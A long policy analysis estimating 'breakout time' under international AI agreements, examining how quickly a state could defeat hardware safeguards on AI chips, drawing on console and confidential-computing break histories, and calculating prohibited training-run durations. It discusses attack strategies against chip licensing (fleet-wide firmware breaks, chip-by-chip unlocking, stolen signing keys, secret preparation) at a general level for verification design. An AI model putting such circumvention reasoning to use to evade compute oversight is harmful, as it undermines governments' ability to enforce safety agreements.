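*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that governments treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium". This comparison suits export controls, which aim to keep a scarce item out of the wrong hands. For measuring breakout time, chips are more like centrifuges, because they do the work and can be reused for another forbidden run.

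Trained models are the closest thing to enriched uranium, since they give a state a head start. Counted in operations alone, this head start looks small. Training a model with 10^24 FLOP takes a tenth of the computation of a 10^25 FLOP run and a thousandth of that of a 10^27 FLOP run. By contrast, enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

The count probably understates how much a model helps. A model can produce training data for its successor and assist the engineers who build it. Further training can also add abilities with much less compute than the original run used, which is why the draft by Scher and colleagues limits further training separately. Barnett and Scher note that if fine-tuning could make an existing model dangerous, governments would have to monitor much smaller amounts of compute.

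Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium and watch it leave the country, but they cannot confirm that a state has given up a model, because it could delete the model in front of them and keep a copy elsewhere. Anyone can already download some models, including DeepSeek-V3, which is over the draft's limit. A new training run just over the limit might therefore give a state little that it does not already have, much as Iran's first small steps over its enrichment limit did not bring it close to a bomb. A breakout time for AI needs to include the size of the run, as in "seven months to 10^26 FLOP".

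Algorithms can accumulate in the same way. Forethought discusses Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a pause agreed between the United States and China. Companies would publish their new algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A state that broke the deal could start using the banned algorithms almost at once, which would shorten breakout time. Counting chips or operations would not reveal this stock of algorithms.

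### How the two cases differ

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect and largely in private hands. Hatz replies that nuclear concepts can still help people describe precisely how the two cases differ. Breakout time is useful in this way, as long as analysts don't expect AI chips to behave like centrifuges.

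The biggest difference from nuclear breakout is that a state can copy a method of defeating hardware safeguards. Nuclear secrets leak too, and Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spies undermined security at the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still had to build the plants that made its bomb material. If a software method works on every chip of one type, a state can apply it to a hundred thousand chips almost as soon as it works on one. A method that needs physical work on each chip is more like enrichment, because the labour grows with the number of chips.

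Breakout time for AI chips can fall overnight because a method for breaking a safeguard can be copied. Iran's breakout time fell over several years, while inspectors counted the centrifuges in its declared plants. The delay from a chip safeguard could fall from months to days when one team breaks it, or when a state buys or steals the method from another. Other countries might keep relying on the old estimate.

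AI chips are also numerous. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimated that the world had about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and projected 100 million by December 2027. On that path, there would be about 40 million at the end of 2026, and a 100,000-chip cluster would use 0.25% of them. By comparison, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges before the deal. A state that already has large data centres can skip the building stage, so its breakout time is shorter.

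Some of these chips could be hidden before an agreement begins. The discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate that China, starting a year before the agreement, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear proof. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If those chips had no safeguards, the state could use them without having to break any. Ansari points out that border detectors can't find chips because, unlike nuclear material, they aren't radioactive. Hidden chips therefore shorten breakout time and make any estimate of it less certain.

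The difficulty of making chips lengthens breakout time only for a state that lacks chips or has given them up. Iran might be able to replace lost centrifuges within months, but a state without advanced chips would need far longer to build its own chip industry, because it could not easily replace suppliers such as ASML.

AI can also speed up the research that produces better AI, whereas enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin faster. Forethought warns that under Plan A, a secret project might reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a week. This assumes that chips pile up for years during the pause and that AI does most of the research. A smaller speedup would still shorten breakout time and make it harder to estimate, because outsiders would have to judge how much a state's own models were speeding up its research.

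The last difference is that AI has no agreed "significant quantity", which is the largest source of imprecision in the measure. Leading states have not agreed which training runs would be dangerous, although *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) finds remarkable agreement among them that advanced AI could threaten national security. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI internationally. Only four give a size above which they would ban training, and those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

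At full speed, 10,000 H100s would finish the smallest of these runs in 28 hours and the largest in a little over three years. By contrast, published estimates of the work needed for one uranium bomb differed by about a fifth. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. If those were H100s at full speed, they would perform between 3 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP, near or above the top of the range for these runs.

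In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of their work, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest another way to choose a limit, based on the size below which others would fail to find a cluster. They estimate this size at about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the state makes no effort to conceal the cluster. An agreement could cover only runs that need more chips than that, which would make the limit easier to enforce, but a smaller run could still be dangerous.

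### A pause with years to spare

In September 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, an advocate of pausing AI proposed using the Iran deal's method. Governments would decide how much warning they needed and work backwards to the most capable model they could allow. Breakout time would run until a model reached a dangerous capability, such as the ability to improve itself without human help or to help someone carry out a biological weapons attack. Under the proposal, a skilled, well-funded team starting from the best permitted model should need two to three years to reach that point.

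The argument depends on progress getting faster. Each model helps to build the next, so going from 80% to 100% of the way to danger takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. A model could be harmless in itself and still leave too little time to catch a state that builds on it. Because such forecasts are rough, the proposal adds a large allowance for error. If an estimate of three years turns out to be three times too long, governments still have a year. The same error would reduce one year to four months and two years to eight months, so the lower end of the proposed range does not protect against it.

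Gan's model supports the idea that progress speeds up, but suggests that the pause would have to begin very early. In the model, AI at full speed takes 18 months to get from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, so less than two years remain from any point between the two milestones. The second half of the distance takes only about three months. Going from 60% to 80% of the way takes about five weeks, and the final 20% takes about three weeks.

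Limiting chips would help. Gan assumes computing capacity doubles every six months, but if it stayed constant, the same equations would give about 32 months for the whole distance, which is within the proposed range. From the halfway point, they would still give less than eight months. The 18-month figure is a judgement Gan took from the AI Futures Project, so these results test the argument's logic and do not predict dates. *Additional research for Plan A* also favours an early start, because secret projects become much more worrying once AI has automated coding.

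The proposal's own estimates suggest that the world may already be too close to danger. The proposal predicted that AI would be able to fully improve itself within one or two years at the current pace, and it called for companies to delete some of their strongest models, including GPT-6. But publicly available models were only six to eight months behind, so a state could start again from those even if every private model were deleted. Adding the two estimates gives a breakout time of 18 to 32 months, so deletion alone might not bring it to two years. Governments would also need to restrict chips and trust that nobody had kept a copy of the deleted models.

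A more basic problem is that nobody knows how to measure the distance to dangerous capability, which is why Scher and colleagues settled for a limit on FLOP. The time to a training run of a stated size is a cruder measure, but inspectors can check most of its inputs and engineers can estimate how much time a safeguard adds. Their proposal's allowance for error also works with this measure. If other countries need six months to detect and stop a breakout, they could ask for an estimated breakout time of 18 months, which would still be enough if the estimate were three times too long.

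## How long it takes to defeat the safeguards

The time a safeguard adds has two parts. A state first has to find a method that defeats the safeguard, which is a research project that could take weeks or years. It then has to apply the method to enough chips for the forbidden run. This is closer to factory work, and how long it takes depends mostly on whether the state can copy the method from one chip to the next.

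### Fleet-wide and chip-by-chip breaks

In a fleet-wide break, a state finds a way to defeat the safeguard and can then apply it to all its chips at almost no extra cost. A flaw in the chips' firmware, the basic software that controls the device, could allow this. Data centres routinely install software on thousands of machines at once, so applying the break to every chip might take only hours or days. A chip-by-chip break requires physical work on every chip, and some chips won't survive it.

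*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an operating licence that manufacturers could add to existing chips through a firmware update. Petrie's top priority is to prevent attacks that are cheap to repeat on thousands of chips. Physical attacks would still be possible, but they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on that scale.

In simplified form:

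time to defeat = time to find a method + (chips needed × hours per attempt) ÷ (success rate × workstations × hours worked per day)

The last term, a number of days, is close to zero for a fleet-wide break. For a chip-by-chip break, no one has good figures. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a series on the sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, think that states can probably break even the best enclosures now available, but that the cost per device is difficult to estimate. The inputs in this table are therefore invented. They are based on 200 workstations running day and night, with every failed attempt destroying a chip.

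| Unlocked chips needed | Hours per attempt | Success rate | Time to unlock them | Chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 | 90% | 3 months | 11,000 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 50% | 5.5 months | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 40 | 50% | 4.6 years | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 50% | 17 days | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 50% | Less than 2 days | 1,000 |

The size of the forbidden training run matters as much as the quality of the protection. A state that wants to exceed the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 FLOP, would need to unlock very few chips, because a thousand H100s can perform that much computation in twelve days at full speed. Physical protection that delays a 100,000-chip cluster by months might delay this smaller run by a couple of days. A state could also begin training on the first chips while it unlocked the rest.

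Whether attacking thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible, as Ansari believes, depends on how much the state wants the result. In the second row of the table, the state would destroy chips worth about $3 billion. No company would accept that loss to avoid a licence fee, but a government that expected a decisive military advantage might. The delay is a more dependable obstacle than the cost, although money can shorten it. With 1,000 workstations instead of 200, the 5.5 months in the second row would fall to about 33 days, if the state could obtain the equipment and train the staff.

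Some breaks combine the two kinds. Physical work on a single chip may reveal a secret, such as a signing key, that is useful on many others. Designers can prevent this by giving every chip its own secrets, so that the attacker has to repeat the work on each chip.

### Covert and overt attackers

Petrie and Aarne distinguish between covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to avoid detection, and overt adversaries, who don't mind being detected. A company evading domestic rules would be covert. It could trust only a few employees with the secret, although dozens took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. It could open only as many chips as it could plausibly report as lost.

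A state cheating on a treaty would also work in secret at first, but it could assign hundreds of specialists to the work. It might have helped design or manufacture the safeguard, which would give it a chance to plant a weakness. Inspections and intelligence work would still limit how many chips it could physically alter.

In an overt breakout, a state might assign thousands of experts to look for flaws. Petrie and Aarne expect that it could turn any flaw in the guarantee processor's logic into a method that works on its whole fleet. If it found only a physical weakness, it could set up a systematic process to disable the safeguard on one chip after another. They say the speed would depend on the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and cost of each modification. But they don't estimate any of these, or how long the experts would need to find the first flaw.

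*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which independently checks for a licence. The design aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. It is meant mainly to stop a secret private project with around $1 billion. The paper describes defending against a state that openly unlocks its own chips as the "ambitious" case.

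Petrie's design is meant to force an attacker to defeat a chip's blocks one by one without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas in most computer security an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks and each attempt on a block succeeds 99.9% of the time, with any failure ruining the chip. Only about one chip in 22,000 would survive. At a 99.99% success rate, more than a third would. If each block took one minute, a chip would occupy a workstation for about a week, so 200 workstations would need almost a year to unlock 10,000 chips even if every attempt succeeded.

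That arithmetic is too favourable to the defender, for two reasons. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker must defeat every block and in another that defeating most of them would be enough. If half were enough, about one chip in 150 would survive at the 99.9% rate. The calculation also assumes that the blocks fail independently, but a flaw in their shared design would affect all of them. Anyone who stole the licensing authority's key could also issue valid licences without touching a chip.

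Petrie gives only one duration, for a variant of the block that uses no cryptography. That variant would resist guessing for about a year, after five years of normal use. Petrie doesn't estimate how long a state would need to defeat a complete chip. The 2025 designs describe the attacker in some detail but provide no breakout time.

### How long earlier protections lasted

Companies have long sold devices designed to limit what their buyers can do with them, and the record of how long those limits lasted is the best substitute for a direct estimate for AI chips. In February 2021 Nvidia tried to keep its new RTX 3060 graphics card available to gamers by halving the speed at which it could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The company promised several layers of security. The limit lasted about a month before Nvidia itself released a driver without it (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases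 GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). Nvidia had accidentally included code meant for internal development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*.

Nvidia extended the limit to other cards, and outside developers of mining software tried to defeat it. One group recovered about 70% of full speed. In May 2022, about 15 months after the first limited card appeared, another group, NiceHash, recovered all of it on the RTX 3080 Ti. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* also reports that hackers had threatened earlier that year to publish a way around the limit unless Nvidia met their demands. Nvidia had put a revised version of the limit on cards released in 2022, and within weeks of fully unlocking the RTX 3080 Ti, NiceHash had recovered 90% of the speed on those cards too (Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash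 Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*).

This case resembles a fleet-wide break of a licence on AI chips because Nvidia made the hardware, the owners had the cards, and anyone could download the finished method. Petrie points out that a licence would be easier to build because it doesn't have to distinguish mining from other work. But a state would have far more skill and money than the mining groups, and Nvidia was protecting only the supply of graphics cards to gamers. The first failure also shows that a manufacturer's mistake can eliminate the time needed to find a method.

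Game consoles have a longer record. Their makers want to stop owners from running copied games, and owners can open the machines at home. *Playstation 3 Hacking*, written while that console was still unbroken, reports that it took two weeks to break the Apple TV, one month for Nintendo's Wii, two months for Sony's PSP and twelve months for Microsoft's Xbox 360. The better-protected devices took longer to break. The PlayStation 3 lasted four years, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*.

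The group that broke it had a different explanation for the four years. Sony had allowed owners to run Linux, so many skilled people had no reason to attack the console until Sony withdrew that option. Time since release can exaggerate a device's strength because it includes years in which few people tried to break it.

The Xbox One is the defenders' strongest example. Microsoft released it in 2013 after putting unusual effort into protecting it, and no one publicly broke it at the hardware level until March 2026 (Pure Xbox (2026)). The break, by the researcher Markus Gaasedelen, gave complete control of the console, and Microsoft could not repair it with an update (Schneier on Security, *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026)). But it worked only on the original model and was impractical for widespread use (TweakTown, *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026)). A break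 that comes after twelve years and must be repeated on each chip is close to the best result one could expect from a safeguard on AI chips. However, Gaasedelen had to build new tools, and a state's chip laboratories might have had equivalent ones from the beginning.

Confidential computing is the closest technical comparison, because current AI chips already have it. It hides a customer's data from the server's owner and lets the machine prove remotely what it is running, which a treaty inspector would also want to know. In autumn 2025, academic researchers defeated the versions in Intel and AMD processors. One attack, disclosed in September, took less than 45 minutes and used equipment costing under $1,000 (*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*). Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. A second attack in October, on newer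 machines, cost about the same. Its targets included a version of Intel's protection that had been on the market for less than three years.

The October attack also undermined Nvidia's version. Using keys taken from the main processors, the researchers could run AI work without the protection the system was supposed to guarantee (The Hacker News (2025)). A state that did this could send inspectors false assurances about its chips. The attack would not by itself unlock a chip that needs a licence to run.

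| Protection | Who broke it | Time from release to public break |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's mining limit | Nvidia by accident, then mining software developers | 1 month, then about 15 months for a full break |
| Wii | Hobbyists | 1 month |
| Xbox 360 | Hobbyists | Up to 12 months |
| PlayStation 3 | Hobbyists | 4 years |
| Xbox One | A security researcher | Over 12 years |
| Intel's newer confidential computing | Academics | Less than 3 years |

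None of these attackers had a state's resources, so the times are better read as upper limits than as forecasts. They also measure only the time to a public break, and someone may have succeeded earlier and kept quiet. However, several of the products were never meant to withstand this kind of attack. Ansari notes that confidential-computing systems generally don't promise to resist sophisticated physical attacks. That these features were broken in 2025 is strong evidence against relying on today's AI chips, but weaker evidence about a safeguard designed to withstand such attacks.

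A few specialised devices do better. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under a US government standard for physically protecting cryptographic equipment. No one has publicly broken any of them, although researchers did break an older IBM model. These devices are much smaller than an AI chip and give off much less heat. An AI chip can produce 1,200 watts of heat, which has to pass through the enclosure.

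It would be prudent to assume that a determined state could defeat a licence added by firmware to existing chips in months at most. A purpose-built safeguard might last for years, but the only evidence for that is the Xbox One and a handful of devices that no state is known to have attacked.

### Whether AI shortens the search

AI could shorten the search for flaws most in safeguards that depend on firmware. A state could have AI systems continuously examine the code that checks a licence or counts operations, so the work of "thousands of experts" might no longer require thousands of people. The manufacturer can run the same search before release, which helps most if the code is short and rarely changes. Once chips are in use, however, the manufacturer has to write and test each repair and owners have to install it, while a state can use a flaw as soon as it finds one.

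AI would help less with physical attacks. A model can't alter a chip, and a laboratory still needs time on its instruments and sample chips it can destroy. AI might help engineers interpret measurements or reconstruct a chip's design. O'Gara and colleagues note that machine learning can overcome some established defences against extracting information from hardware, and that microscopes and other tools for attacking chips are getting cheaper. They also note that shrinking features and more complex packaging make a chip's security circuits harder to locate. No one has yet measured the net effect for an AI chip.

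AI is therefore likely to shorten the search for a fleet-wide break more than it shortens the work of breaking chips one by one. A safeguard that forces an attacker to handle every chip would become more valuable if AI made software flaws easier to find.

### Preparing in secret

A state can look for a way to defeat the safeguards long before it breaks an agreement, and finding a flaw in the firmware leaves no trace on the other chips in the fleet. The state can act as a covert adversary during the search and as an overt one afterwards, when it can use thousands of people and no longer needs to hide.

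If the state has prepared a method that works on the whole fleet at once, the safeguard may add almost no delay once the breakout begins. If the method has to be applied chip by chip, the state can still buy the equipment, train the staff and practise on spare chips in advance, but it can't alter the main fleet early without the risk that inspectors will find the marks. Preparation therefore can't easily remove the time needed to alter the main fleet.

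In the earlier example, a safeguard takes eight months to defeat, a forbidden run takes two months, and other states need four months to stop it. If the breakout is open, the other states need no time to detect it, and a state starting from nothing would take ten months, leaving them six months to spare. If the state had already spent six of the eight months finding the method in secret, it would finish in four months, just as the others were ready to act. With a fleet-wide method, it would finish in two months, as if the chips had no safeguard.

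A state could also save up valid licences. If each licence allows a month of computation and the state has saved three, it can train for three months after the authority stops issuing them, without defeating the safeguards. Petrie's 2024 proposal would require chips to prove they have used their old licences before receiving new ones. The 2025 design makes saving harder, because a block accepts only a licence for its latest random number and loses its allowance when the power goes off.

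The safest assumption for an open breakout is therefore that the state has already found a method and needs time only to apply it. Under this harsh assumption about preparation, a safeguard that depends only on firmware has hardly any value. The assumption may be too harsh where the defenders can make prepared methods expire.

### Updates, bounties and redundant designs

An update can make a secret method useless even if the defenders never learn that the method existed. The security module that CNAS proposes would force owners to install updates that repair known flaws. Suppose updates arrive every three months and each one breaks the state's method. If the state needs one month to find a new method, it has a working one two-thirds of the time, and if it needs six months, it never has one. Real updates are less effective because they mostly repair flaws that someone has reported, and a flaw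 known only to the state may survive many of them.

Updates have other limits. Petrie warns that an attacker could exploit a single flawed version of the firmware indefinitely on chips last updated before that version's release. A state that has openly left an agreement will also refuse new versions. And updates can't repair the circuits. Sony stopped one attack on the PlayStation 3 in 2010 with an update but had no practical way to stop the next one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects that safeguards on AI chips will probably have irreparable flaws unless governments and companies make a major effort. The paper estimates that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

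Without a replacement programme, flawed chips would remain useful for years. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. A state that found a flaw that can't be fixed could keep it secret for most of that time and still have a valuable fleet of chips to use it on.

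Bounties are payments to outsiders who find and report flaws. CNAS recommends them along with official teams of test attackers, and suggests starting with a public prize for breaking the security features on current AI chips. A state's own researchers wouldn't claim the prize, but others might find the same flaw and get it repaired. A prize would also provide some of the missing data on the search time. If a large reward for a fleet-wide break went unclaimed for two years while capable teams were trying, that would be better evidence than any estimate now available, though it would show only what people willing to publish could do.

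With redundant designs, a state has to find several ways to break the safeguards instead of one. The Xbox One used this approach for most of its software, with separate protection for each layer, and breaking one version didn't open later updates (Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026)). Petrie would put several types of security block on the same chip, with different cryptography or none, and use different licensing keys for different batches. If a state had an even chance of secretly defeating each of three designs, it would have a one-in-eight chance of having defeated all three.

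That figure again holds only if the designs fail independently. Three designs from the same company might share a mistake, and a state that had taken part in manufacturing might have weakened all of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests moving the checks onto separate hardware, which engineers could strengthen or replace without changing the AI chip. But a state may also find separate hardware easier to disconnect. Petrie and Aarne raise this problem for components added after manufacture, and would put the chip and the added device inside one protective enclosure. The state would then have to open an enclosure for every chip or group of chips it wanted to use, and a larger enclosure would give it more chips each time it succeeded.

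## How long the prohibited training run takes

Once a state has working chips, a short formula gives the time it needs for a training run:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of one chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that goes into training the model.

An H100 can perform 990 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. A hundred thousand H100s would finish it in 29 days, or in 12 days at 100% utilisation. These figures, and those below that use the same inputs, are this report's own calculations.

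Many developers don't reach 40% utilisation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady training on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and restarts brought the average down to 18%. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% and a peak of 31% on up to 512 older A100 chips. At 20%, the run in the example would take 58 days instead of 29. But an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which a forum comment on *My picture of the present in AI* describes as the likely standard for new frontier models. With 8-bit arithmetic, the run would take about 15 days at 40% utilisation and 29 days at 20%.

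We can check the formula against Llama 3.1-405B, because Meta published unusual detail about it. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta used 16,384 H100s. At 40% utilisation, the formula gives 68 days. An Epoch researcher commenting on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* gives Llama 3 as an example of runs that take up to 90 days. A 90-day run would imply utilisation of about 30%. An estimate from the formula could easily be wrong by a third, and by more for a team with less experience than Meta's.

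### Frontier runs and national chip stocks

The largest training run on public record is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Developers no longer publish training compute for most leading models, so estimates for 2026 depend on guesses about their chips. The comment on *My picture of the present in AI* assumes 200,000 H100s working in 8-bit arithmetic for three months at 40% utilisation, which gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* uses the same figure for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and forecasts 2 × 10^28 FLOP by 2028.

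A run of 10^26 FLOP is about five times the size of GPT-4's training run and well below the 2026 frontier. A state that wanted to match the frontier would need about ten times as much computation, which would take 292 days on 100,000 H100s.

Leading states have far more chips than that. *Largest AI Data Center* puts worldwide sales through 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. On those figures, China would have had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch also estimates that smuggled chips amount to 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's stock, which implies the same total. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*.

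These stocks are growing fast. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google (Epoch AI's *AI chips*).

A state would probably run the job in one or a few large data centres. The table applies the formula to three real sites and to a cluster of 1,000 H100s, at 40% utilisation. The capacities come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, *Huawei Horinger* and list of data centres. Epoch converts chips to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, so the times are approximate.

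| Cluster | H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cluster | 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 9 hours | 36 days | 1 year |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | 130,000 | 5 hours | 22 days | 7 months |
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,500,000 | Half an hour | 2 days | 19 days |

The shortest times are unrealistic because developers can't keep dividing a training run among more chips without losing efficiency. But the table shows that the training itself adds little time for a state with large data centres. If no safeguards on the chips prevented it, such a state could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

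### When chips join the run one by one

A fleet-wide break unlocks all the chips at once, so the formula applies unchanged. With a chip-by-chip break, the number of working chips grows each day, and the state can start training before it has unlocked them all.

Suppose the state unlocks the same number of chips every day and adds each one to the run at once. After t days at u chips a day, it has u × t chips running. On average over the period it has had half that number, so the run has received u × t² ÷ 2 chip-days of work. Setting this equal to the chip-days needed and solving for t gives:

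time = √(2 × chip-days needed ÷ chips unlocked per day)

| Size of run | Chip-days needed | Time at 500 chips a day | Time at 50 chips a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29,000 | 11 days | 34 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | 34 days | 108 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 108 days | 342 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 29 million | 342 days | 3 years |

Making each chip ten times harder to unlock therefore makes the run only about three times longer (√10 ≈ 3.2). When unlocking is slow, the run lasts longer, so the chips the state unlocked first do more of the computation and it needs fewer chips in total. At 500 chips a day, the state has unlocked 54,000 chips by the time it finishes the 10^26 run, compared with 17,000 at 50 a day.

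The time to unlock a full cluster can therefore greatly overstate the delay. The state in the earlier example, which unlocks 60 chips a day, would need 4.6 years to unlock 100,000 chips but could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 312 days.

The time needed also grows with the square root of the size of the run. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times stricter than one of 10^26, so a state could exceed it in a tenth of the time. To make the smaller run take 108 days, a safeguard would have to keep the state from breaking the safeguards on more than five chips a day. With 200 workstations and half of all attempts failing, each attempt would have to take 20 days.

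These times assume that the state already knows how to unlock the chips and does so at a constant rate from the first day. In practice it would probably start slowly and speed up as it trained staff and bought equipment. If the number of chips unlocked per day rose steadily from zero, ten times as much work per chip would make the run only about 2.2 times as long.

The calculation also assumes that new chips can join a run that has already started. Epoch AI thinks this is possible with engineering effort. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites the developers of a 102-billion-parameter model, who saw training speed fall from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second when they went from 16 to 60 servers. They had to reorganise how the servers shared the work to recover the lost speed.

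If chips could not be added during the training run, the state would have to choose how many to unlock before it started. At 500 a day, the quickest plan would be to unlock about 38,000 chips in 76 days and train on them for another 76, or 153 days in total. At 50 a day, it would unlock 12,000 and finish after 484 days. Both plans take about 40% longer than they would if chips could be added during the run, but unlocking chips ten times more slowly still makes the total time only 3.2 times as long.

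A stock of chips without safeguards would shorten the run, and it would save more time if the safeguards on the other chips were harder to defeat. Suppose the state starts with 10,000 chips without safeguards, about the number that Koopmanschap and Barten thought could escape notice in a single cluster. If it unlocks 500 chips a day, the 10^26 run would take 90 days instead of 108. If it unlocks 50 a day, the run would take 196 days instead of 342.

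### The longest useful run

A state with few chips could in principle train for longer. Developers normally avoid very long runs because a run that lasts for years may be overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this to derive a limit on how long a run is worth continuing.

Imagine a developer that wants the best possible model by a fixed date and has to decide when to start. In a run of 100 days, waiting one more day costs 1% of the training time. It also lets the developer start with slightly better chips, better algorithms and a larger budget. If these together improve by more than 1% a day, waiting is worthwhile, and if they improve by less, the developer should already have started. The best length is the one at which the gain and the loss are equal:

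longest useful run in years = 1 ÷ (g_hardware + g_algorithms + g_spending)

Each g is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses factors of 1.37 for computing power per dollar, 3 for the efficiency of algorithms and 3.5 for spending on frontier training. Their logarithms are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to 2.67. The longest useful run is then 0.375 years, or about 4.5 months. In November 2026 Epoch put the factor for computing power per dollar at 1.49, which shortens the longest useful run by a few days.

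A developer that can add chips during a run has less reason to wait for a larger budget, because it can spend the money when it arrives. Epoch therefore leaves spending out and gets 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a more detailed equation for a developer that can add chips during a run but keeps its original algorithms. With Rahman's growth rates, it gives about 6.3 months.

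The formula works better as an upper limit than as a description of what developers do. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* found that the longest of 95 past runs lasted six months. The developers used chips that were on average two and a half years out of date, and those who answered questions said they didn't plan around hardware progress in this way. According to the Epoch researcher's comment, developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late.

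An agreement that slowed AI progress would remove much of this pressure. Rahman assumes that under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, hardware would improve by 6% a year and algorithms by 50%, while spending would grow by 3%. These rates reduce the sum of the logarithms to 0.49 and extend the longest useful run to 740 days. If progress stopped completely, the formula would set no limit.

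Most of this change depends on slower algorithmic progress. If hardware and spending slowed as Rahman assumes but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the longest useful run would last only about ten months. A violator might then do better to wait for the next improvement than to start a two-year run.

A long secret run becomes rational under a halt because nobody else is likely to overtake it. At 2026 growth rates, a state would need about 21,000 H100s to perform 10^26 FLOP within 4.5 months. With 740 days, it would need about 4,000. The 342-day run in the unlocking example would be too slow to be worth finishing at 2026 growth rates, but worth finishing under a halt.

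A longer run gives others more time to notice, since inspectors make more visits and more employees have the chance to report what they know. Rahman expects this to push violators towards shorter runs. But a shorter run needs more chips, and with them more sites and more money, which also attract attention. Rahman concludes that some violators, including those training the most capable models, would probably choose long runs.

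This extra time exists only if the state hides the violation and is short of usable chips. A state that breaks out openly would want to finish before others act, so it would use as many chips as it could unlock. In that case, the training-time formula and the unlocking rate determine the time to plan for, however slowly AI is advancing elsewhere.

### Set-up and failed runs

The training-time formula assumes a working cluster. A state without a suitable data centre has to build one, and according to Finke the fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months. The fastest planned one-gigawatt site would take twelve months, and Epoch puts the usual time for that size at about two years. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs much less power. Epoch's figures for one large American site, with 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts, imply about 160 megawatts.

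A state that uses its own data centres avoids this delay, but if it has to open the chips in a laboratory, it must still remove and reinstall them and test the connections. Software can cause further delays. The developers discussed in *From Detection to Recovery* had repeated compatibility problems with new Nvidia chips, and a fault in loading the training data once meant the system took over eight hours to start.

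The state could also use scattered hardware instead of one large cluster, but it would need more chips and the run would cost more.

Chips also break down during the run. Meta reported 419 hardware failures in 54 days of training Llama 3.1-405B, or one for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every half hour and about 1,400 during the 29-day run. Developers save their progress regularly so that they can resume after each failure, but restarting takes time. Sevilla and colleagues cite another Meta project in which engineers could not keep a cluster of 128 servers training for more than a day or two before someone had to find and fix a failure. Chips that technicians have opened and altered would probably fail more often.

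Some problems delay the run more than a restart does. A mistake in the training method may become clear only weeks into the run, and the state then has to discard part of the work. If it found such a mistake on day 15 of the 29-day run and had to start again from the beginning, the run would take 44 days.

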